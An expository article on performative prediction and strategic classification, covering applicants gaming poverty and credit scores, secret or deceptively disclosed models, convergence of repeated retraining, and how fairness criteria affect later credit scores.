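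Measuring only accuracy can completely miss the effort applicants put into changing their behaviour. If everyone changes by the same amount, a weighted sum predicts as well as before, because the rule can subtract the common shift. Yet applicants may have worked hard just to keep the same rank. The researchers' method lets the institution count that effort as a loss, but the robust rule they tested in Kenya minimised only prediction error.

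### Gaming a score and improving what it measures

In the Kenyan experiment, every response was gaming, because making more phone calls to satisfy an app doesn't raise anyone's income. An exam may work differently, because a student who studies for a better mark can learn more. In that case, both the feature and the outcome change, and the institution may want to encourage the response.

Whether a response counts as improvement depends on what causes the outcome. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' example, a family buys books because a model of student success counts them. The purchase is an improvement if having books at home helps children learn. If books only indicate that the parents are well educated, buying them changes the prediction but not the child's success. The original data, in which homes with more books have more successful students, would look the same in both cases. Miller, Milli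 and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem.

One response is to use only features that cause the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats features as either impossible or effortless to manipulate, when most lie in between. Using only causal features can also discard useful information, because a feature that is only a symptom of poverty may still identify poor families well if it is hard to fake.

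Poverty scores also give applicants a reason to look worse off. A family that hides its television changes its score but not its living conditions. If it sells the television or turns down better-paid work, it becomes poorer, so the score is accurate but the programme has caused some of the poverty it measures.

Changing a feature can also reveal something useful about the applicant. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, manipulation sometimes improved predictions because it was easiest for the people the institution wanted to select. A carefully tailored cover letter could work this way if good candidates need less effort to write one. A language model that writes these letters for everyone removes much of that difference in effort. Under the cost model, employers should then learn less from the letter, even if every applicant's letter gets better.

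### Keeping the formula secret

If people can't see the rule, they may not know what to change. Kenyan participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though this too could have been due to chance. The ordinary rule's typical error was $4.00 when the rule was secret, compared with $4.93 when participants could see it.

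Keeping the ordinary rule secret had a much smaller advantage over the robust rule. The robust rule had an error of $4.31 when everyone could see the formula, about 8% above the ordinary rule's error in secret. An institution that relies on secrecy keeps that 8% advantage until someone works out the formula, and risks a loss of 23% if that happens. Some institutions can't keep everything hidden, because the European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

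When Colombia began its second SISBEN census in 2003, it used a new questionnaire and kept the scoring formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in that census. People can often guess which answers will hurt them without seeing the formula. Björkegren and colleagues describe an Indonesian study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey.

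A worse possibility is that the institution publishes one rule and uses another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, imagine a bank whose website lets applicants try out a credit model while a different, secret model makes the decisions. If θ_D is the disclosed model and θ_M is the one that the bank really uses, the bank's expected loss is

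DPR(θ_D, θ_M) = E[ℓ(z; θ_M)], with z drawn from D(θ_D).

The bank can now choose one model to influence people and another to judge them. It can't do worse than with one model for both purposes, because it could always use the same model for both. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, for certain well-behaved loss functions, the bank does strictly better with two models whenever the best single model is not stable.

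The poverty programme with two groups shows why announcing a false cutoff is tempting. Suppose the programme announces a cutoff of 34 but secretly accepts everyone whose recorded score is below 50. No family with a true score above 50 can afford to get below 34, even with connections, so none of them tries. Every truly poor family gets in, whether or not it lowers its score. The programme makes no mistakes in either group, which it couldn't achieve by announcing its real cutoff. But the poor families who paid to get below 34 wasted their money, because they would have been accepted anyway.

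Deception can also change the outcome. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues turn the coin example from *Performative Prediction* into one about loans, in which a forecast of repayment makes repayment more likely. With μ and ε both at 0.2, the best honest rule has an expected squared error of about 0.183. If the bank instead tells half its applicants that they are certain to repay and the other half that they are certain to default, true repayment rates move to 80% and 20%. The bank secretly predicts those rates, and its error falls to 0.16. Its forecasts become more accurate partly because it pushes some people towards default.

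An institution might hold back for fear of losing customers. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues represent this with a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models. They find that it narrows the gap but closes it only as the penalty approaches infinity. They argue that people who need credit, work or public services often can't go elsewhere, so the institution has little reason to set the penalty high. In their view, regulators should hold it responsible instead. Their model assumes, however, that people keep believing the disclosed rule. In the poverty example, a family with a score of 45 that was accepted without doing anything would have good reason to tell its neighbours, who might then doubt the rule.

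## A lender that retrains its credit model on applicants who adapt

The researchers in Kenya built people's responses into their rule in advance, but they needed an experiment to estimate those responses. Institutions usually take the simpler approach of collecting new data from time to time and refitting their models. When a lender does this, applicants adapt to each new model, so the next data differ from the last. Perdomo and colleagues asked under what conditions this cycle settles, and whether the lender then has a good model.

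### Stable and optimal rules

A rule is stable if no other rule has a lower expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, a stable rule θ_S satisfies

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.

A lender that deploys a stable rule and then retrains gets the same rule back. A rule is optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk:

θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

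The definitions of stability and optimality differ only in the distribution used to evaluate each candidate rule. A lender can check whether its current rule is stable by comparing all the candidates on the data that rule produced, but to check whether it is optimal, the lender has to compare each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

In the loan version of the coin example, a favourable prediction makes repayment more likely. X is +1 for applicants with a good credit record and −1 for those with a poor one. The lender predicts a repayment probability of ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ and ε are both 0.2, as before.

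The best fit to data gathered under a rule θ is μ + εθ, since this matches the true probabilities. A lender that starts without predictions (θ = 0) gets 0.2 from its first fit, then 0.24, then 0.248. The sequence approaches 0.25, where retraining changes nothing because 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. In general, the stable rule is μ/(1 − ε).

The optimal rule comes from writing the performative risk as a function of θ. The expected squared error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true probability, plus the variance of repayment itself:

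PR(θ) = (μ + εθ − θ)² + ¼ − (μ + εθ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Rule | θ | Predicted repayment (good / poor record) | Actual repayment (good / poor record) | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% / 16.7% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.183 |

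The first fit predicts repayment rates too close to 50% because its data were collected before anyone made predictions. The stable rule predicts both groups' rates exactly. The optimal rule's predictions are off by nearly 7 percentage points for both groups, yet it has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions push repayment rates further from 50%, which makes repayment easier to predict. Part of that gain comes from extra defaults among applicants with a poor record, of whom only 23.3% repay, compared with 25% under the stable rule. "Optimal" here means best for the lender's loss, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering it steering.

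Retraining would lead the lender away from the optimal rule. On the data that the optimal rule produces, a rule with θ = 0.267 has an error of 0.179, which looks better than the optimal rule's 0.183. But if the lender switches, borrowers respond to the milder predictions and the error rises to 0.186. A lender with a stable rule never sees another rule look better on its data, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers.

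Some problems have a rule that is both stable and optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) gives the example of a travel-time forecast on a road that drivers avoid when the forecast is long. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in the sun, rain adds 12, and each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. A rainy-day forecast of 38 minutes then comes true, because 30 + 12 − ½ × 8 = 38. This model has no randomness, so the forecast has zero error and steering could not improve on it. In the loan example, repayment stays partly random even when the lender knows the exact probabilities, so the lender can gain from changing them.

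### When retraining settles down

The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** Changing the rule by one unit moves the data by at most ε: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola ½γθ², so it has one clear minimum.
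- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a case by one unit changes the slope of the loss in θ by at most β.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds,

‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖.

If εβ/γ = 0.5, for instance, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance to the stable rule by a factor of about 1,000. In the loan example, each round cuts the distance to a fifth of what it was, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

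The proof compares two rules, θ and φ, that the lender might have deployed. Let G(θ) be the rule the lender gets by fitting to D(θ).

1. On D(φ), the average loss has a slope of zero at G(φ), because that is its minimum. (The full proof also handles minima at the edge of the allowed range.)
2. D(θ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖ away from D(φ), and each unit of movement in the data changes the slope by at most β. On D(θ), the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
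3. Strong convexity means that the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The minimum on D(θ) is G(θ), so the slope at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Putting steps 2 and 3 together gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the rules closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then converges from any starting rule to the same rule, which further retraining leaves unchanged.

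### When retraining never settles

Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition is necessary, in the sense that retraining can fail if any one of them is missing.

The simplest failure occurs when a small change in the lender's prediction causes a large jump in defaults. Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate θ between 0 and 1. If it predicts less than ½, it lends so freely that everyone defaults. If it predicts ½ or more, it screens so strictly that nobody does. A lender that predicts 0 sees everyone default and retrains to 1. It then sees no defaults and retrains to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No prediction comes true, so no rule is stable. There is still an optimal rule under squared error, which is to always predict ½ and be wrong by ½.

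Retraining can also alternate forever, even when the response is smooth and extremely weak. Suppose the loss is y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y = εθ, where ε is positive. The rule θ = 0 is stable. But if the lender starts at 0.5, the outcome is slightly positive, so the lender minimises its loss by choosing −1. That makes the outcome slightly negative, which sends the lender to +1, then back to −1. This happens however small ε is, because a loss without curvature does not limit the size of the step. Strong convexity mostly affects how fast training reaches the best rule in ordinary learning, but here retraining may never converge without it.

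An overly strong response to the model is enough to cause the last kind of failure. With squared error and an outcome of y = 1 + εθ, γ equals β, so the theorem requires ε < 1. Each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, θ becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. With ε = 1.5, it becomes 1, 2.5 and 4.75 and keeps growing.

When retraining does converge, the stable rule may still be some way from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

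‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. For small ε the two rules must be close, so a lender facing a weak response loses little by retraining until its model stops changing. In the loan example, the rules are 0.083 apart with ε = 0.2 but only 0.004 apart with ε = 0.02.

### The credit simulation

To see how retraining might behave with realistic data, Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 borrowers from a credit-scoring competition on Kaggle. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted, because the researchers chose a roughly balanced subset. Each record has 10 features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: the share of available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans.

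The lender uses logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. Each applicant then chooses new features x′ to lower that sum at the least cost, by maximising

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

For the three changeable features, the solution is x′ = x − εθ. The cost is quadratic, as in the Kenyan experiment, and ε is one divided by the cost. Since a change of one unit in θ moves each applicant by at most ε, the sensitivity of the whole distribution is also at most ε. Changing the features never affects whether someone defaults, so every response is gaming.

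Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. A version with only two features made it possible to plot the performative risk as a surface. On that surface, retraining ended close to the lowest point when ε was small, but swung back and forth without settling when ε was large.

The theorem explains little of this convergence, because its condition held for only one of the tested values, ε = 0.01. The researchers had added a penalty on large weights that set γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the limit on ε was at most about 0.027. The features are measured in standard deviations, so at ε = 0.01 a weight of 1 leads applicants to move a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Updating the rule by one small gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although no tested value met the stricter condition the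 researchers had proved sufficient for that method. Both conditions guarantee convergence even for the hardest problem of this type, and this problem was evidently much easier.

One likely reason is that the simulation assumes every applicant responds by moving exactly the same amount, a shift that a weighted sum can absorb, whereas real applicants differ. The simulated lender also avoids the problem of selective labels, because it finds out whether each applicant defaults. The borrowers' records are real, but their behaviour towards the lender is assumed, so the simulation tests the mathematics and gives no evidence about how often real credit models stabilise.

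Later researchers have relaxed the theorem's assumptions, mostly one at a time. They also specify how the population responds in their experiments, so those experiments have the same limitation.

### Learning from one applicant at a time

The theorem assumes that the lender sees the entire distribution D(θ) before each retraining. Perdomo and colleagues extended it to finite samples, but the number of cases needed in each round grew exponentially with the number of features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this exponential growth by using stochastic gradient descent, in which the lender adjusts the rule slightly after each new case.

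The lender can separate updating its parameters from deploying them, which ordinary training treats as one decision. Only deployment moves the population. If the lender deploys after every case, the expected squared distance to the stable rule falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, the same rate as in ordinary learning. If it collects a batch of cases between deployments, it can use far fewer deployments, but the batches have to grow. In simulations, deploying after every case generally worked better when the population responded weakly, and batching when it responded strongly. Both methods still need a strongly convex loss and ε < γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also proved that this limit, rather than the stricter one in the original paper, is the exact threshold for gradient descent on the full distribution.

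### Neural networks

Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters rules out neural networks, whose loss usually has many local minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires strong convexity in the predictions, a condition that squared error meets for any kind of model. It also models the population as responding to the predictions rather than the parameters, which makes sense because applicants never see a network's parameters.

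Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter condition on the data because they measure the shift with the χ² divergence, which compares the probability of each case under two distributions. The divergence is infinite if a case is possible under one rule and impossible under another. The response in the first credit simulation breaks this condition, because moving every borrower by a slightly different amount puts the recorded data on entirely different points. An example in the paper shows that if the earth mover's distance simply replaced the χ² divergence, retraining could alternate between two models.

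Their own simulation therefore has applicants respond differently, though it starts from the same Kaggle data. The lender rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the network's prediction and δ is a constant. A rejected applicant replaces their changeable features with those of another person chosen at random. For networks, the theory guarantees that retraining gets close to a stable rule if δ is above about 0.67. A small network with six hidden units did converge with δ at 0.7 and 0.9.

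A large δ also limits the network's effect on rejections. At δ = 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90% chance of rejection, and the network's prediction can add at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee extends to neural networks, but in this example it holds only when at least two-thirds of applicants redraw their features regardless of the model.

### Using data from earlier rounds

Repeated retraining, as defined so far, uses only the latest data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lets the lender mix in data from earlier rounds. This leaves the stable rules the same, because once the rule stops changing, all the rounds in the mixture have the same distribution.

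Mixing data from earlier rounds with the latest data helps when retraining overshoots. Suppose the outcome is 1 − θ and the loss is squared error. A lender that starts at θ = 0 and uses only the latest data alternates between 1 and 0. If it averages the last two rounds, its next values after 0 and 1 are 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.5625, which approach the stable rule, 0.5. When the data move steadily in one direction, averaging slows convergence. With an outcome of 1 + 0.5θ, the distance to the stable rule eventually shrinks to about 64% of its previous size in each round, compared with 50% for a lender that uses only the latest data.

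For a variant of the neural-network setting, Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging two rounds raises the limit on the quantity corresponding to εβ/γ from 1 to about 1.155, a gain they call modest. This result requires the population's response to meet a further mildness condition. They also show that, under the original assumptions, no method that uses only the latest data can guarantee faster convergence than (εβ/γ)^k, and no method that mixes old and new data can guarantee faster convergence than (εβ/2γ)^k.

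In their version of the credit simulation, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that followed each deployment, especially early on. Larger windows reduced the change further, but each increase helped less than the last and used more memory and computing time.

### Applicants who respond late

Applicants may take months to hear about a new model, and someone who closed a credit card because of an old one can't easily undo it. The original theory excludes this by assuming that the same rule always produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop that assumption and let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the rule:

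d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t),

where Tr is a fixed "transition map" that the lender doesn't know.

A stable point is now a pair: a distribution that stays the same as long as the lender keeps its rule, and a rule that is the best fit to that distribution. Suppose ε limits how much the new distribution can change with either the rule or the previous distribution. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

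ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β.

When γ and β are equal, this means ε < ½ instead of ε < 1. The following example shows that the stricter limit is necessary. Each outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the lender's rule. Because the rule matches the previous outcome, that outcome counts twice, and each round multiplies the change in the rule by 2ε, which shrinks it only if ε < ½.

In one of the two credit simulations, 70% of the population's distribution in each round comes from the response to the current rule and 30% carries over from the round before. If the lender leaves a rule in place, 70% of its eventual effect is visible in the first round, 91% in the second and 97% in the third. An evaluation soon after launch would therefore understate the shift. In the other simulation, three groups of applicants learn about new rules at different speeds. In both simulations, retraining settled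 quickly when ε was small. When ε was large, the rules cycled, which had not happened in the version without memory.

### Searching for the optimal rule

All these methods aim for a stable rule, on the assumption that it will be good enough. A lender that wants the optimal rule has to find out how people respond to rules other than the current one. The most direct way is to deploy slightly different rules and compare the results. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a version in which the lender splits its applicants in half, adds a small random change to the rule for one half and subtracts it for the other, and then moves the rule towards whichever version did better.

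In the loan example, a lender at the stable rule, θ = 0.25, could use θ = 0.30 for half of its applicants and 0.20 for the rest. The average errors would be 0.184 and 0.194, which give a slope of −0.01/0.1 = −0.1, so the lender should increase θ. The lender doesn't need to know μ or ε, but it does need many outcomes. With two independent random samples, the difference would reach twice its standard error only with nearly 4,000 applicants in each half. More features add more directions to explore, and the bounds that Lee and Zrnic prove get worse accordingly. The two halves also have to respond separately, which is doubtful if applicants talk to each other.

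Comparing the two halves shows which direction lowers the performative risk, but following it leads to the optimal rule only if the risk has a single local minimum. Even a strongly convex loss doesn't ensure this, because the shift in the data can make the risk concave. In the formula for the loan example, the factor 1 − 2ε would become negative if ε were above ½. The search therefore replaces an assumption about the loss with one about the loss and the population's response together. This assumption is less familiar, and a lender can't check it in advance without knowing D(θ).

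### Changes that the lender did not cause

Lee and Zrnic also bring in the outside causes that the basic theory leaves out, such as recessions, new laws and rival lenders:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t.

Here P_t is a distribution that changes over time for reasons unrelated to the lender's model, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its share of the data in round t. P_t can represent applicants who ignore the model.

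Lee and Zrnic find that applicants who don't respond to the model help retraining converge. The condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is their smallest share of the data in any round. If they always make up at least half of the data, the limit on the sensitivity ε at least doubles. In the earlier example, where the outcome was 1 + 1.5θ, retraining diverged. If half of the applicants instead have a fixed outcome of 1, the average outcome is 1 + 0.75θ, and θ converges to 4.

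But feedback can also amplify the effect of outside changes on the stable rule. If the outcome in the half that doesn't respond to the rule rises from 1 to 2, the overall average at first rises by only ½. After the lender retrains and the other half responds, the stable rule moves from 4 to 6. A lender that saw its model drift by 2 might blame a large change in the economy, even though its own feedback caused most of the drift.

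Because the stable rule can keep moving, Lee and Zrnic add up the lender's extra loss in each round compared with that round's stable rule, instead of asking whether retraining converges. They call this total stability regret. Under the relaxed condition, it is at most a constant multiple of the initial distance to the stable rule plus the distance the stable rule travels over time. Retraining therefore works well if outside conditions change slowly, but may always lag behind if they change quickly.

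The experiment testing this used a credit-card dataset of 30,000 people, although the simulation drew applicants from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to 1,500 of the records. When the outside group jumped to a new random position every round, regret was lower if that group's share shrank quickly. When the group stayed in place, regret was lower if its share remained large, and lowest if it made up all of the data. Low regret here means only that the lender stayed close to the current stable rule, which may be far from the optimal one.

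## Loan approvals and the later credit scores of two groups

A loan changes a borrower's credit score even if the borrower doesn't try to influence the lender. Rules meant to make lending fairer change who gets a loan, so they also change later scores, not always for the better.

### Two fairness criteria

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. A lender that could foresee every default would approve only those 80 and 50 applicants. This satisfies equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but it violates demographic parity.

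In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity partly for this reason. They also objected that a lender can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. To compare the costs, they used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They considered a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. With separate cutoffs for each racial group, the lender would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. With a single cutoff, it would keep 99.3%, but Black applicants who would not default would be much less likely to qualify than white ones.

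These figures leave out what the loans do to the borrowers.

### From approvals to later scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, added one round of feedback. In their model, a score rises by 75 points after a repaid loan, falls by 150 after a default, and stays the same if the bank refuses the loan. If p is the chance of repayment, an approved applicant's expected change is

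75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. Its expected profit, in units of that earning, is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 4/5. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would gain 7.5 points on average, but the bank would lose money on the loan. At 60%, the bank loses more, and the applicant's score also falls by 15 points on average. So some extra approvals help the applicants, and further ones hurt them.

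For a whole group, the average change in score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the bank approves, and Δ(x) is their expected change. Liu and colleagues plot Δμ against the group's approval rate and call the result the outcome curve. If the bank approves the likeliest repayers first, the curve rises until the next applicant's chance drops to 2/3, and falls from there on.

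For example, suppose that repayment chances in a disadvantaged group, A, are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the bank approves a fraction β of the group, the group's average score changes by Δμ = 75β − 112.5β² points. A bank that only wants profit approves the top 20%, which raises the average by 10.5 points. The best approval rate for the group is 33%, which raises it by 12.5 points. At 47% the gain falls back to 10.5 points, and at 67% it is zero.

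Liu and colleagues call a rise in a group's average credit score "improvement" and a fall "active harm." "Relative harm" means the group's average ends up lower than it would under the profit-seeking bank, even if it still rises. In the example, relative harm begins at an approval rate of 47% and active harm at 67%. The profit-seeking bank never causes active harm in this model, because a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the applicant's expected score.

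A fairness criterion doesn't tell the bank which approval rate to use, only that some quantity must match across groups. The bank can approve more people in group A or fewer in the other group, B, and will choose the cheapest combination. Suppose repayment chances in group B range evenly from 75% to 100%, so that the profit-seeking bank approves 80% of its members. The result for group A then depends on how large it is:

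| Group A's share of applicants | Demographic parity: A's approval rate and average change | Equal opportunity: A's approval rate and average change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32%, +12.5 | 31%, +12.4 |
| 20% | 50%, +9.4 | 41%, +11.8 |
| 5% | 70%, −2.3 | 51%, +8.8 |

When group A is small, the bank loses much less in total from bad loans to its members than from refusing good customers in group B. The bank therefore meets the criterion mostly by approving more people in group A, including many who are likely to default. Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can cause active harm in this way.

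Equal opportunity is gentler than demographic parity here, but the paper also describes settings in which demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity harms it. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to approve fewer people in that group than it would with no criterion. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group A, the disadvantaged group, 20 have a 95% chance of repaying and 80 have a 10% chance. In group B, 50 have an 85% chance and 50 have a 70% chance. A profit-seeking bank approves only the 20 in group A with a 95% chance and the 50 in group B with an 85% chance. This covers 70% of the expected repayers in group A but only 55% of those in group B. Equal opportunity requires these percentages to be equal, and the bank loses the least profit by refusing about four of the 20 applicants it would have approved in group A.

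Banks may also underestimate how well a disadvantaged group repays and therefore approve too few of its members. In that case, a fairness criterion that increases approvals is more likely to help the group. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the group's average score directly, instead of applying a fairness criterion, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the first example, a bank that could afford the lost profit would approve 33% of group A, but it has to know how loans affect scores to find that rate.

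### Results on the 2003 scores

Liu and colleagues applied their model to the 2003 scores of Black and white borrowers, whom they weighted at 18% and 82% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, which is active harm, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules caused active harm. At that ratio, a bank breaks even only if an applicant has a 91% chance of repaying, so it refuses many applicants whom a loan would help, and a fairness criterion can do more good by approving some of them.

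The scores are real, but Liu and colleagues assumed the changes of +75 and −150. The records show whether a person fell behind on any account, and the model uses the rate at which this happens as the risk of default on the new loan. Hardt and colleagues point out that falling behind on any account is much more common than defaulting on one new loan. At a score of 620, the risk is 18% for any account and about 2% for a new loan. The expected change at that score is +34.5 points with the 18% risk, but would be +70.5 with a 2% risk. Someone who falls behind on an old credit card would also lose points even if the bank refused the new loan. The simulation therefore probably finds harm at lower approval rates than a real lender would.

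### Fair before deployment, unfair after

A rule can stop meeting a fairness criterion once lenders use it, even if nobody's features change. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) explain in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that many criteria compare predictions with outcomes, and that predictions are often made in order to change those outcomes.

They give the example of a tool that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. In their made-up population, applicants with low incomes have a 30% chance of buying a home without a loan and an 81% chance with one. Before lenders use the tool, they approve 30% of these applicants, so about 45% become homeowners. The tool predicts that applicants with low incomes will not become homeowners, which is correct for 55% of them in each of two groups. The tool is fair by the criterion of equal predictive values, which requires a given prediction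 to be right equally often in each group.

Suppose lenders then use the tool to find people who need help, and approve 80% of the low-income applicants in the poorer group. About 71% of them now become homeowners. The tool's prediction that they won't is therefore correct for only 29% of them, while it remains correct for 55% in the other group, so the lenders' use of the tool makes it fail the fairness criterion. The same approvals close the gap in homeownership. When Mishler and Dalmasso's figures for high-income applicants are included, homeownership rises from 75% to 85% in the poorer group and stays at 84% in the other.

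Demographic parity still holds in this example because it ignores outcomes and the applicants' incomes stay the same, but it would fail if loans changed the score used for approval. The bank in the table that approves 50% of each group has a default rate of 25% in group A and about 6% in group B. If every defaulter's score drops below the cutoff and the bank keeps its cutoffs, it will approve 37.5% of group A and 47% of group B in the next round.

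Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing predictions with what would happen under one fixed decision, such as no loan. Without loans, 30% of low-income applicants in each group would become homeowners, so the prediction that they won't is correct for 70% of them, however many loans the lenders approve. Nobody observes what an approved applicant would have done without the loan, so the lender has to estimate it. The approach also assumes that an applicant's outcome without a loan stays the same between rounds, which is false if an earlier loan has left them richer or deeper in debt.

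One round may also be too short to judge a criterion. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) used simulations to study fairness over longer periods. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites it among several studies that found enforcing a criterion in every round may not make the whole period fair, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

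### Making the criteria compatible

A lender usually can't satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Suppose 80% of group B and 50% of group A would repay a loan, and the lender has the same error rates in both groups, approving 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The approval rates still differ, at 76% for group B and 55% for group A. The predictive values differ too, since 95% of approved borrowers repay in group B and 82% in group A.

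Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no rule can satisfy two of the three criteria (equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal predictive values) unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Neither exception helps much on a fixed dataset. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, observe that a decision-maker who can change the population may be able to make the outcome equally common in both groups. If 80% of each group came to repay, the lender in the example would meet all three criteria with its current error rates.

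Somerstep and colleagues mostly study hiring, where workers train if the employer's rule makes training worthwhile. In their first model, workers have one skill and the employer sets a cutoff on one test score. The disadvantaged group either starts with lower skills or finds training more expensive. The employer can't both close the skill gap and keep error rates equal across the groups. Closing the gap requires a stronger incentive for the disadvantaged group, and so a different cutoff. But because the test is equally accurate for both groups, different cutoffs produce different error rates.

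The problem becomes solvable when workers have several skills and training can improve only some of them. Suppose the disadvantaged group starts one point lower on the scale that determines productivity. Suppose also that each worker trains by an amount equal to the weight the employer puts on a trainable skill. If the employer uses a weight of 1.5 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for the other, the disadvantaged group trains one point more and catches up. The different weights also affect who gets hired. The employer can correct for this by adjusting the weights on the skills that training can't improve, which changes its error rates without changing anyone's incentive to train.

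Somerstep and colleagues prove that with enough skills of both kinds, many rules make the groups equally productive and satisfy all three criteria. The proof assumes bell-shaped skill distributions, quadratic training costs and only one kind of disadvantage at a time, although they also report a numerical example with both. The result applies only in the long run, which a labour market reaches slowly as new workers replace old ones. To use such a rule, an employer would also have to score two people with identical test results differently because of their group. Liu and colleagues note that even separate cutoffs for loans may face legal challenges.

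### When the fairer rule also costs the lender less

On a static test set, making a profit-maximising rule fairer costs the lender money. Valdrighi and colleagues ask when this is still true after the rule has changed the applicants. They combine the two aims in one objective,

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight on fairness. For each λ they find the best rule on the data from before deployment. They then let the decisions change everyone's score and apply the same rule again.

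Approving an applicant at the lender's break-even point, an 80% chance of repaying, earns nothing on average today. Suppose that repaying would raise the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. The lender's expected profit on that loan would then be 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next loan and lose nothing more. Approving the applicant today is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round, while refusing is worth nothing. A lender that gives fairness a small weight approves a few more applicants near this point, and its later loss falls.

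This comparison counts only the lender's results in the second round. Approving an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.25 today. If repayment raises that chance to 85%, the approval is worth about 0.19 in the next round, which doesn't cover the initial cost. The argument is therefore strongest for small changes near the break-even point.

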